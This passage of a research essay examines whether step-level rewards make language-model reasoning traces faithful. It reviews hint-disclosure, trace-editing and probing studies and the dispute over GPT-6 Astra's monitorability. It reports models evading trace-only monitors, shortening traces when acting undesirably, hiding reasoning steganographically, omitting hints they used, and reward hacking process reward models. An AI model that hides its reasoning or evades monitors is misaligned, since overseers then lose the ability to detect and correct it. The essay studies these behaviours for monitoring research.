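More time and better annotators would remove many labelling errors. But even a grader who judged every step correctly, including in proofs that now take experts hours to check, would still see only the text. A grade based on text alone cannot favour a model that uses its steps over one that writes the same steps and ignores them.

### Equal text earns equal reward

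Let x be the question, z the trace and y the answer. For a given question, a language model assigns a probability P(z, y | x) to every combination of trace and answer it could write. A step reward is a number R(x, z) that a person or a program computes from the question and the trace. Training tries to raise its average over everything the model might write:

expected reward = Σ P(z, y | x) × R(x, z)

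The sum runs over all traces and answers. The model's parameters affect it only through P, and it has no term for activations or attention. Two models that assign the same probability to every combination of trace and answer therefore have the same expected reward, even if one adds up its written lines and the other retrieves the total from memory.

Rewarding the final answer as well doesn't help, because the answer is also text. Replacing the annotator with a process reward model, or asking a very capable judge how faithful the trace seems, doesn't help either. A grader could compare answers across several questions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their reversed pairs, but two models that write the same text with the same probabilities on every question would still get the same average score, even if their internal computations differ.

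This limit follows from the field's standard mathematics. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe writing as a sequence of states. Each state consists of the prompt and the tokens so far, and each action adds one token. The reward for a step depends on the prompt and all the tokens up to the end of that step. They also say that a good reward should encourage faithful intermediate steps, which is difficult under this definition because a state contains only tokens. If honest reasoning and post-hoc rationalisation produce the same tokens, a reward model that reads only tokens has to give them the same score.

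Barez and colleagues approach the problem through the philosophy of explanation. In the 2025 version of their paper, they count a statement in a trace as irrelevant if the model would reach the same answer with that statement replaced by its opposite. An annotator who reads a finished trace doesn't see what the model would have answered after the replacement.

Researchers have also described models that correct their own errors without saying so. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, a model may calculate the third side as 16, then a few lines later use the correct length, 13, in the sum. The 13 cannot have come from the written calculation. A step grader would mark the 16 as wrong, and training would make such errors rarer. But a model that computes 13 in a way it doesn't write down could satisfy the grader by writing 13 both times. The written reasoning would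 then be correct, and readers would lose the only visible sign of the unwritten computation.

### Traces that the two models rarely write

The two models that multiply 17 × 24 almost fit the argument, because their text differs only after a mistake that neither model often makes. Here the trace is their first two lines, and the answer is the sum in the third. After a correct trace, both models answer 408. After a trace that contains 17 × 4 = 78, Model A answers 418 and Model B still answers 408.

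Suppose each of them writes 78 once in a thousand attempts. Their expected rewards can then differ by at most 0.001, for any reward between 0 and 1. With 96 attempts per problem, as in DeepMind's experiment, the slip would appear on about one problem in eleven.

If the reward is for the final answer, even this tiny difference favours the wrong model. Model B ignores the slip, answers 408 and earns the reward, while Model A adds up its lines and loses it. (A model that rereads its steps and corrects the slip earns the reward too.)

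Step feedback could in principle favour Model A, because 340 + 78 = 418 is correct and 340 + 78 = 408 is not. But DeepMind's labellers, and OpenAI's in the main phase of its project, did not judge steps after the first mistake on their own merits, so their labels would not credit Model A for the one line where the two models differ.

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so two models with exactly the same P must also respond in the same way to every edited trace. Their internal computations could still differ, but no experiment on their text would reveal it. The argument is therefore weaker when applied to causal dependence, because the reward can reflect a difference there, although ordinary training hardly ever samples the traces where it appears. Researchers who edit traces can produce those traces as often as they like.

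### What equal reward leaves open

Many different networks would earn the same reward, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. But training does not pick among them at random, and the argument doesn't show which one it will produce.

Ordinary learning shows the gap in this argument. Networks often learn rules that also work on new questions, even though the same reasoning implies that reward on the training questions cannot favour those rules over memorisation. A network that had memorised the answer to every training question would earn the same reward on those questions as one that had learned arithmetic.

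Training starts from one pretrained network and makes many small changes to it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each written solution changes the parameters in proportion to

R(x, z) × ∇ log P(z, y | x)

The second factor measures how strongly each parameter affects the probability of the text the model has just written. This depends on the network's internal structure, so two networks can write identical text and earn identical rewards but still change in different ways. Their later behaviour may then diverge.

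Using the written steps may be easier to learn. When 340 and 68 are already in the text, the network only has to copy and add them, whereas Model B needs room in its layers for the whole multiplication. This advantage can be large. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, small transformers failed to learn four-digit multiplication through ordinary fine-tuning, but learned to do it without written steps once the researchers gave them extra help, such as removing the steps gradually.

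The shortcut is easier on other tasks. If a model has a country's capital stored in its weights, it can name the capital without using the geography it writes first. Yu and colleagues' small model came to rely less on its trace in 19 of 40 tasks, although they never rewarded it for doing so.

Equal rewards therefore do not show that Model A and Model B are equally likely. Researchers have to measure the share of each for every kind of task, as Hong and colleagues did for two-digit multiplication, because a high step reward does not measure it.

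### Problems that a model cannot solve without writing

Defenders of reasoning traces have a good reply, which is that on some problems Model B cannot exist.

The network can do only a limited number of consecutive operations in a single run, and a result that has reached the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 operations, each needing the result of the one before, and the network can do at most 50 per run. The network then needs at least 20 runs, and the first 19 must each pass their result on through the text.

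If someone changes one of those results, the later operations start from the wrong value. Likewise, if step rewards make correct interim results more likely, later operations more often start from correct values. On a problem like this, feedback on the text does affect the computation that produces the answer.

Developers can estimate how often the reply applies by comparing a model's accuracy with and without a trace. If it solves 5% of a set of problems without a trace and 90% with one, it needed the trace to solve at least 85% of them.

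That alone does not show that the content of the trace mattered, since Baherwani and colleagues found that meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, can also raise accuracy. But filler is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. It lets the model do more operations in parallel but not a longer chain of them, so the content has to matter when a task requires a long enough chain.

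OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses a version of this reply. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra could not hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required that reasoning. The company therefore inferred that the risk of the model evading its monitors may be largely limited to harmful tasks it can do without written reasoning.

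### Dependence without a full account

Even where the reply works, it guarantees much less than a faithful trace. In the example with 1,000 operations, the model has to write only 19 interim results, and a reader would have to guess the 50 operations before each one. Every line of a trace comes from a run that nobody sees, so a model that can do more in one run can leave larger gaps between lines.

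The model also doesn't have to write down why it chose those steps. In the earlier example, the colleague's remark about 418 led to a wrong line that an annotator could catch, but a trace can omit the reason for a choice and still have every line correct. A company might ask a model to compare two suppliers and mention in the prompt that the manager prefers the second one. The cost calculation is long, so the model has to write it out. It might assume a delivery schedule that favors the second supplier and then do all the arithmetic correctly. If the trace never mentions the manager's preference, an annotator has no reason to penalize any of the figures.

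Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that measured omissions of this kind. Researchers inserted an answer into the prompt and looked at cases where the model adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's inference. It compares the model to someone plotting a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook. They can still use the notebook for train times and prices, as long as they keep the plot out of it. A harmful task may likewise require a lot of writing, none of which reveals the harm. The model's need to write therefore helps a reader of the trace detect harm only if the incriminating part of the reasoning is itself too long to do without writing.

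A model might also write the incriminating part in a form that readers don't recognise, which researchers call steganography. OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra a secret mathematics task to solve alongside its main one. Astra could solve such tasks, but a monitor that read everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. This is encouraging evidence about long hidden calculations, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the monitor doesn't know what kind of reasoning to look for.

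### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

The reply applies only to problems a model cannot solve without a chain of thought, so its value depends on how difficult a problem must be to require one and how fast that threshold is changing.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the limit as a time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

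Redwood treats this figure as a minimum for the amount of reasoning that a model can hide from someone reading its trace. A model that is allowed to write could do more hidden reasoning, because it can write down harmless interim results and reason silently between them.

Astra did far better than this trend would suggest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it on mathematics problems before its release and estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon expected from Astra's general ability. It also reports that AISI had limited time for the test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which could have inflated the result.

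AISI's December figures are higher still. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts Astra at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for models AISI tested earlier. These times estimate how long a strong competition student would need. At one doubling a year, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes would take about two years and nine months. The comparison is rough because Redwood and AISI used different tests, but Astra would fit the old trend only if contamination accounted for most of the jump.

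The 40-minute figure doesn't mean that Astra can carry out 40 minutes of careful calculation in one run. A student may spend most of that time searching for the right idea, which the model may recognise at once from similar problems in its training data. Even so, a correct answer to such a problem no longer shows someone reading the trace that the model needed its written steps.

AISI's wider findings are consistent with this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track several properties that make models monitorable. They report that many of these are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitorability is broader than faithfulness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a system, and a monitor may read a model's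 actions as well as its trace. A model can therefore stay fairly monitorable even if its trace omits a lot, provided that its actions reveal what it is doing.

### Why better predictors need less writing

Part of the rise in no-CoT capability seems to come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This produces the base model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including any step rewards, come later.

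Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The formula gives a perplexity of 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the logarithm of perplexity is essentially the loss that pretraining reduces.

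In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study OpenAI published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the network's architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). They call this no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

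Models can probably reason without writing every step partly because people leave out steps when they write. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working, a model must calculate or recall 408 immediately to predict it well. The same is true of a proof that skips three lines, or a diagnosis that directly follows a list of symptoms. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for doing internally what a careful trace would spell out. This training is also feedback on text, but it works against the aim of process supervision, which is to make the written reasoning match the internal computation.

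The link seems to hold widely. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the capability, without chain-of-thought, of models built from it. The correlation alone does not show that perplexity is the cause, because larger networks with more layers tend to have lower perplexity, and the extra layers also allow a longer chain of operations in one run.

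Developers are unlikely to stop improving perplexity for the sake of readable traces. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. If he is right, perplexity will indicate both how capable a base model is and how many problems its successors can solve without writing out their reasoning.

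The November study also examined controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own trace, such as leaving out certain content. This bears on the necessity reply because a model with good control could write the interim results it needs and little else. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell with longer reasoning and with further training after pretraining, and that it was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't measure how often a model controls its trace unprompted.

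### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded by warning against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models' reasoning is.

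OpenAI's tests partly support the necessity reply. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that the company found no evidence that Astra evaded monitors on tasks it could not do without a trace. On tasks it could do without one, Astra sometimes shortened its trace disproportionately when it was doing something undesirable and knew that a monitor was reading the trace, and it occasionally evaded monitors that saw only the trace. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably. In these tests, the reply applied to fewer tasks than it had for earlier models, because Astra could do more tasks without a trace.

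Researchers disagree about why. Two days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which a network passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. In the example with 1,000 operations, a network that could do 100 operations per run instead of 50 would need only 10 runs, so it would have to write 9 interim results instead of 19. Recurrent depth can therefore shrink the necessary part of a trace without adding parameters.

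Pachocki replied that the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that recurrent depth is the cause. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of his essay, gives the simpler explanation that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write less to reach an answer. He points out that Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

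Raschka's explanation accounts well for shorter traces but less well for AISI's result, because a model that answers without a trace has no backtracking to cut. General ability presumably explains some of that jump, and contamination may too. OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that ability explains much of the fall, but that the fall is too large for ability alone to explain. Recurrent depth remains a plausible contributor, since OpenAI's November study found that some architectures raise capability without a chain of thought, but nobody outside the company can say how large its effect is.

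Developers have some control over how much a model needs to write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes a trade-off between model size and reasoning length. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its trace is easier to monitor, but it takes more computation to run. Step rewards for the smaller model would apply to a trace that contains more of the reasoning behind its answer, but they would still give it no incentive to mention the manager's favourite supplier.

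## Tests of whether trained models use the steps they write

Model A and Model B get the same score when only their written reasoning is graded, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart. They cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it, plant hints in the prompt, or decode the answer from the network's internal activity. These tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another.

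### Cutting a trace short and inserting a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two of the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions and wrote 100 reasoning traces per question, most three to six sentences long.

In the first test, the researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four did not affect it. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the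 other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% because 6% was not an option.

The scores below combine results from every point where the researchers cut or edited the traces. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Score, trace cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
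| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in school science, where it could answer almost every question without it. More surprisingly, on LogiQA, writing out the reasoning barely improved the model's accuracy but often changed its answer. Comparing only accuracy with and without written reasoning would have missed these changes. Larger, more capable models depended less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks studied.

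Dependence on written steps varies just as much in newer models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates what share of individual steps were necessary for the answer in 16 models. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, the share was 91 to 93% on school mathematics but only 36 to 40% when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The estimates for general-purpose models were below 18%.

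An unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its trace, because the model may have corrected the mistake, as in the 17 × 24 example. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that also edits traces, calls this a "silent correction" if the model doesn't mention the error. It counts the trace as unfaithful, even though the model may have read the faulty step closely.

A more general objection is that editing puts the model in an unusual situation. During training, it rarely sees a mistake in its own reasoning that it would not have made, or has to answer halfway through. When it does, it may guess or stop relying on the text. When Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with dots, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, and they suspected the model had seen too little such text in training.

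Researchers can tell Model A from Model B only by using unusual traces, so they cannot avoid this problem completely, but small, plausible edits like those of Hong and colleagues reduce it.

### Planting a hint

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on the steps, but it cannot reveal a cause that the trace leaves out. To look for omissions, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. This is difficult because, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, a model's actual reasoning process may be extremely complex, so researchers add an influence themselves.

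In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a method that adds cues to prompts and checks whether models mention them in their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an opinion from an authority changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the cues in their reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 hint study, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, applied the method to reasoning models, which train with reinforcement learning to write long traces. According to Young, the researchers used six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed answer in an earlier conversation, metadata containing the answer, and the code of a grader that accepts only one option. The test has four steps:

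1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

This experiment produced the disclosure rates given earlier, about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

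The percentages depend heavily on the test's design. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of disclosure. Even on identical traces, one automatic judge classified 69.7% as disclosing the hint, while a combination of keyword search and other judges classified 82.6% that way.

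Models disclosed 79.4% of hints that offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access, compared with 35.5% of hints that presented an answer as the model's own earlier one. The number of active parameters had almost no linear relationship with disclosure.

By a rough keyword count of Young's results, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. A researcher who read only the answers would have missed most of the disclosures.

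### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many traces that fail to mention a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced such traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The models had therefore used some of these traces, although the hint test had classed them all as unfaithful.

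They also gave models the question without the hint, followed by a trace that a model had written after seeing a professor's opinion. The trace did not mention the professor, but it still made models more likely to give the professor's answer. As in the earlier example of the two suppliers, the steps contribute to the answer but don't show why the model chose them.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models may disclose more if they get more attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata. The automatic judge behind these figures missed most of the disclosures that people found. In any case, someone overseeing a model usually reads one trace, so a disclosure in another would not help them.

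Another objection is that the hints are too easy. A model can understand "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore used clues that take some work in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One was a note in a code repository giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR combined such clues with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten unaided attempts. It also replaced multiple-choice questions with ones that required a number, so that a model could not guess the answer.

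METR examined 21,272 traces in which the models could not use the clue without writing out their reasoning. In only three did a model plausibly neither show its working nor mention the clue. Another model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases without one.

These are strong results, but METR's standard for a faithful trace is looser than Anthropic's. A trace passes if it shows the calculation that leads from the clue to the answer, even if the model falsely claims to have seen the numbers in a dream. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. And because models are getting better at solving problems without a chain of thought, newer ones may be able to use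 some of these clues without writing out the steps.

Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models silently followed simple hints much more often than chance would predict, but the rate stayed close to the baseline when the hints required computation. Hint tests are therefore good at finding omissions where a model doesn't need its trace, but their disclosure rates provide little evidence about long calculations.

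### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A model may settle on an answer well before its trace reaches one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer at many points in each trace, using a probe of the model's internal activity, a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

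On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader needed much more of the trace. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the probe and the text reader on GPQA was larger than for DeepSeek-R1, but smaller than on MMLU.

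The researchers also looked at points where a model seemed to change its mind, for example by backtracking. These appeared almost only in traces where the probe had detected a large shift in the model's expected answer, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. However, they did not consistently occur at the same point as the shift.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tried to identify the step at which a model commits to its answer. They tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems, using the logit lens, a technique that converts a middle layer's activity into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, they treated the model as committed to it. They then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the trace.

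The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types:

| Type | What happens | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The trace continues while the internal answer signal barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The internal signal changes sharply, but the trace does not show it | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The internal signal strongly disagrees with the trace | 15.5% |
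| Silent error correction | The two disagree for several steps and then agree again without comment | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The internal signal reaches the answer at least two steps before the trace | 1.4% |

"Confabulated" here describes only the timing. Li and colleagues tested whether the models used these steps by replacing the text of the steps with text from other problems. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. Replacing other steps in the same traces lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This is some evidence that the confabulated steps mattered less, but the difference is small, and a model may ignore a passage because it is obviously about another problem.

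The result also depended on the task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing the supposedly idle steps reduced accuracy by 8.8 points. In a separate test, on several tasks with simple answers, cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave better answers than cutting it one or two steps away, but it made no clear difference on competition mathematics or GPQA.

Li and colleagues then compared three Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1 versions built on the same networks. The DeepSeek-R1 versions had extra training that combined reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output.

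| Parameters | Agreement, Qwen2.5 | Agreement, DeepSeek-R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

The results show no consistent effect. Most of the fall for the largest pair came from one set of questions, and without that set the difference was only 1.2 points. The types of mismatch changed more clearly. In the largest pair, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share of contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. But the number of confabulated steps fell only slightly, from 10,096 to 9,674. Their share shrank mainly because the DeepSeek-R1 version had about 6,000 more contradictory states.

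Reading internal activity avoids the problem of edited traces, but it can mislead in other ways. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, a simple linear probe did little better than chance, while a probe that combined information from many tokens worked well. Researchers who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had not yet formed an answer. A successful probe may also find information that the model contains but does not use.

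An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has worked out its answer. The model derived in its trace that an expression was at least 16, but the logit lens still gave the correct answer, 16, a probability of 0. In the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rose to 1. The lens may have detected when the model was about to write the answer rather than when it had worked the answer out.

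Results on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, are similarly puzzling. The models got almost none of these right without a trace and over 94% right with one, yet the lens often detected the answer long before it appeared in the trace. Li and colleagues conclude that the models resolved the answer internally. The lens may instead have detected one candidate answer that the model had not yet checked.

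To test whether the signal affected the answers, the researchers removed it from the network's activity. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of ProsQA problems, but the effect on GPQA never exceeded 10%. They reported results for the intervention strength that most changed the answer's probability, and strong interventions sometimes made a model repeat fragments of words. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

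### How training on final answers affects traces

Anthropic's hint study also tracked how often a model disclosed its use of hints during training on outcome rewards. According to Pan and colleagues, disclosure rose at first, then levelled off well before the model disclosed every hint. Young describes the gains as modest. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

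Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied when the early improvement occurs. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of cases that a monitor correctly flagged by the share that it correctly cleared. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and clears 75% of the others would score 0.60.

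Most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. On average, the score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.15 with all the data, and 0.06 with science alone. After step 300, progress slowed, and the scores of models trained only on mathematics fell slightly below their peak. Adding instruction-following tasks after other training raised the score again.

Problem difficulty and solution length also affected the score. In the smaller model, training on easy problems gave an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for hard ones. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it earned few rewards for them. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of its solutions from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.29 even though its answers improved slightly, so a more capable model was not reliably easier to monitor.

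It is less clear whether the models relied more on their traces. Higher monitorability scores were associated with more attention to the prompt and often with less attention from the answer to the trace. Because most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, a model could score higher by attending more closely to the prompt. But Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusions of traces and checked whether the answers changed to match. For the larger model, the results correlated strongly with the monitorability scores on most tasks, so some of the improvement may have been in how much the answers causally depended on the traces. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

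Other evidence is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* attributes DeepSeek-R1 models' high dependence on their traces in mathematics to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *RFEval* warns that this kind of training can reduce faithfulness and produce accurate answers with incoherent traces. Yu and colleagues' small model also came to depend less on its trace in many tasks. These studies used different models and measures, so they do not directly contradict one another. Outcome training can make traces more informative, but the effect depends on the task and has not been shown to continue with longer training.

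### Which tested models had step-level feedback

None of these studies reports testing trace use or hint disclosure in a model trained with step-level feedback. Lanham and colleagues tested a model trained with human feedback on its behaviour as an assistant. Xiong and colleagues rewarded only answers and format, and Pan and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning as outcome-based. Young lists the training methods of all 12 models without mentioning step rewards, though the label "RL" could include them. Li and colleagues do not say whether their Llama, Gemma or Qwen models were trained with step rewards.

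The evidence on process supervision is indirect. Li and colleagues suggest that process reward models may reward fluent steps written after the model's answer is already fixed, but they did not train a model to test this. Pan and colleagues report that models with outcome-based training disclosed cues more often than models trained with reward models that evaluate the trace. This is a reason to worry about grading traces, but the models may have differed in other ways, and a reward model can evaluate a trace without grading each step.

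A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on step rewards and the other on final answers, and then edit the reasoning traces of both. *FaithRL* (2026) comes close. It compares step-level rewards with outcome-based training and reports a clear rise in "faithfulness" only with step-level rewards. On mathematics problems, however, it measures faithfulness by having a language model compare each sentence with a reference solution, so a model could get full marks without using any of the steps it wrote.

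## Step rewards in reinforcement learning since 2025

OpenAI used PRM800K to train reward models that ranked finished solutions, without changing the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning with step scores updates that model, so it could in principle teach it to reason differently. But most reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards only the final answer. An influential example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

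### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that using a PRM as the reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that developers would have to keep retraining the PRM.

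DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a reward function to get high scores without doing what people intended. It illustrates this with a reward model for helpfulness, not a process reward model (PRM).

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts at a task and then used it as the reward. The scores from the PRM kept rising, but the model's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the model had drifted from the behaviour the PRM had learned to judge, or that 10,000 attempts were too few.

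Some of the reward hacking is cruder. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one PRM gave high scores to empty or nonsensical responses, and the model learned to write them. With another, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a single step and stop. A third PRM prevented both behaviors, but the model then put its whole solution into one long step, which gave the PRM fewer chances to detect a mistake.

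"Inevitably" may be too strong, because some of the experiments below used step scores without an obvious collapse, though they were much smaller than DeepSeek's.

### What the theory says about answer-only feedback

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that step labels are necessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning to choose steps that earn a high total reward takes no more data with outcome feedback than with process feedback, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

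The theorem requires the training data to cover the steps that a good policy would take. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* calls the relevant measure state-action concentrability. It compares how often a policy reaches a situation s and takes a step a with how often this happens in the data:

C = max [ P(s, a under the policy) / P(s, a in the data) ]

The maximum is taken over every policy under consideration, every situation and every step. A small C means the data include nearly everything a good policy would do.

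Jia and colleagues proved that good coverage of individual steps in the data is enough for outcome feedback, which grades only complete solutions. Researchers had generally assumed that the data needed good coverage of complete solutions. The gap between these requirements can be large. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the data come from random choices. The best policy takes the right option at any given step twice as often as the data do, but it gets all ten steps right 1,024 times as often.

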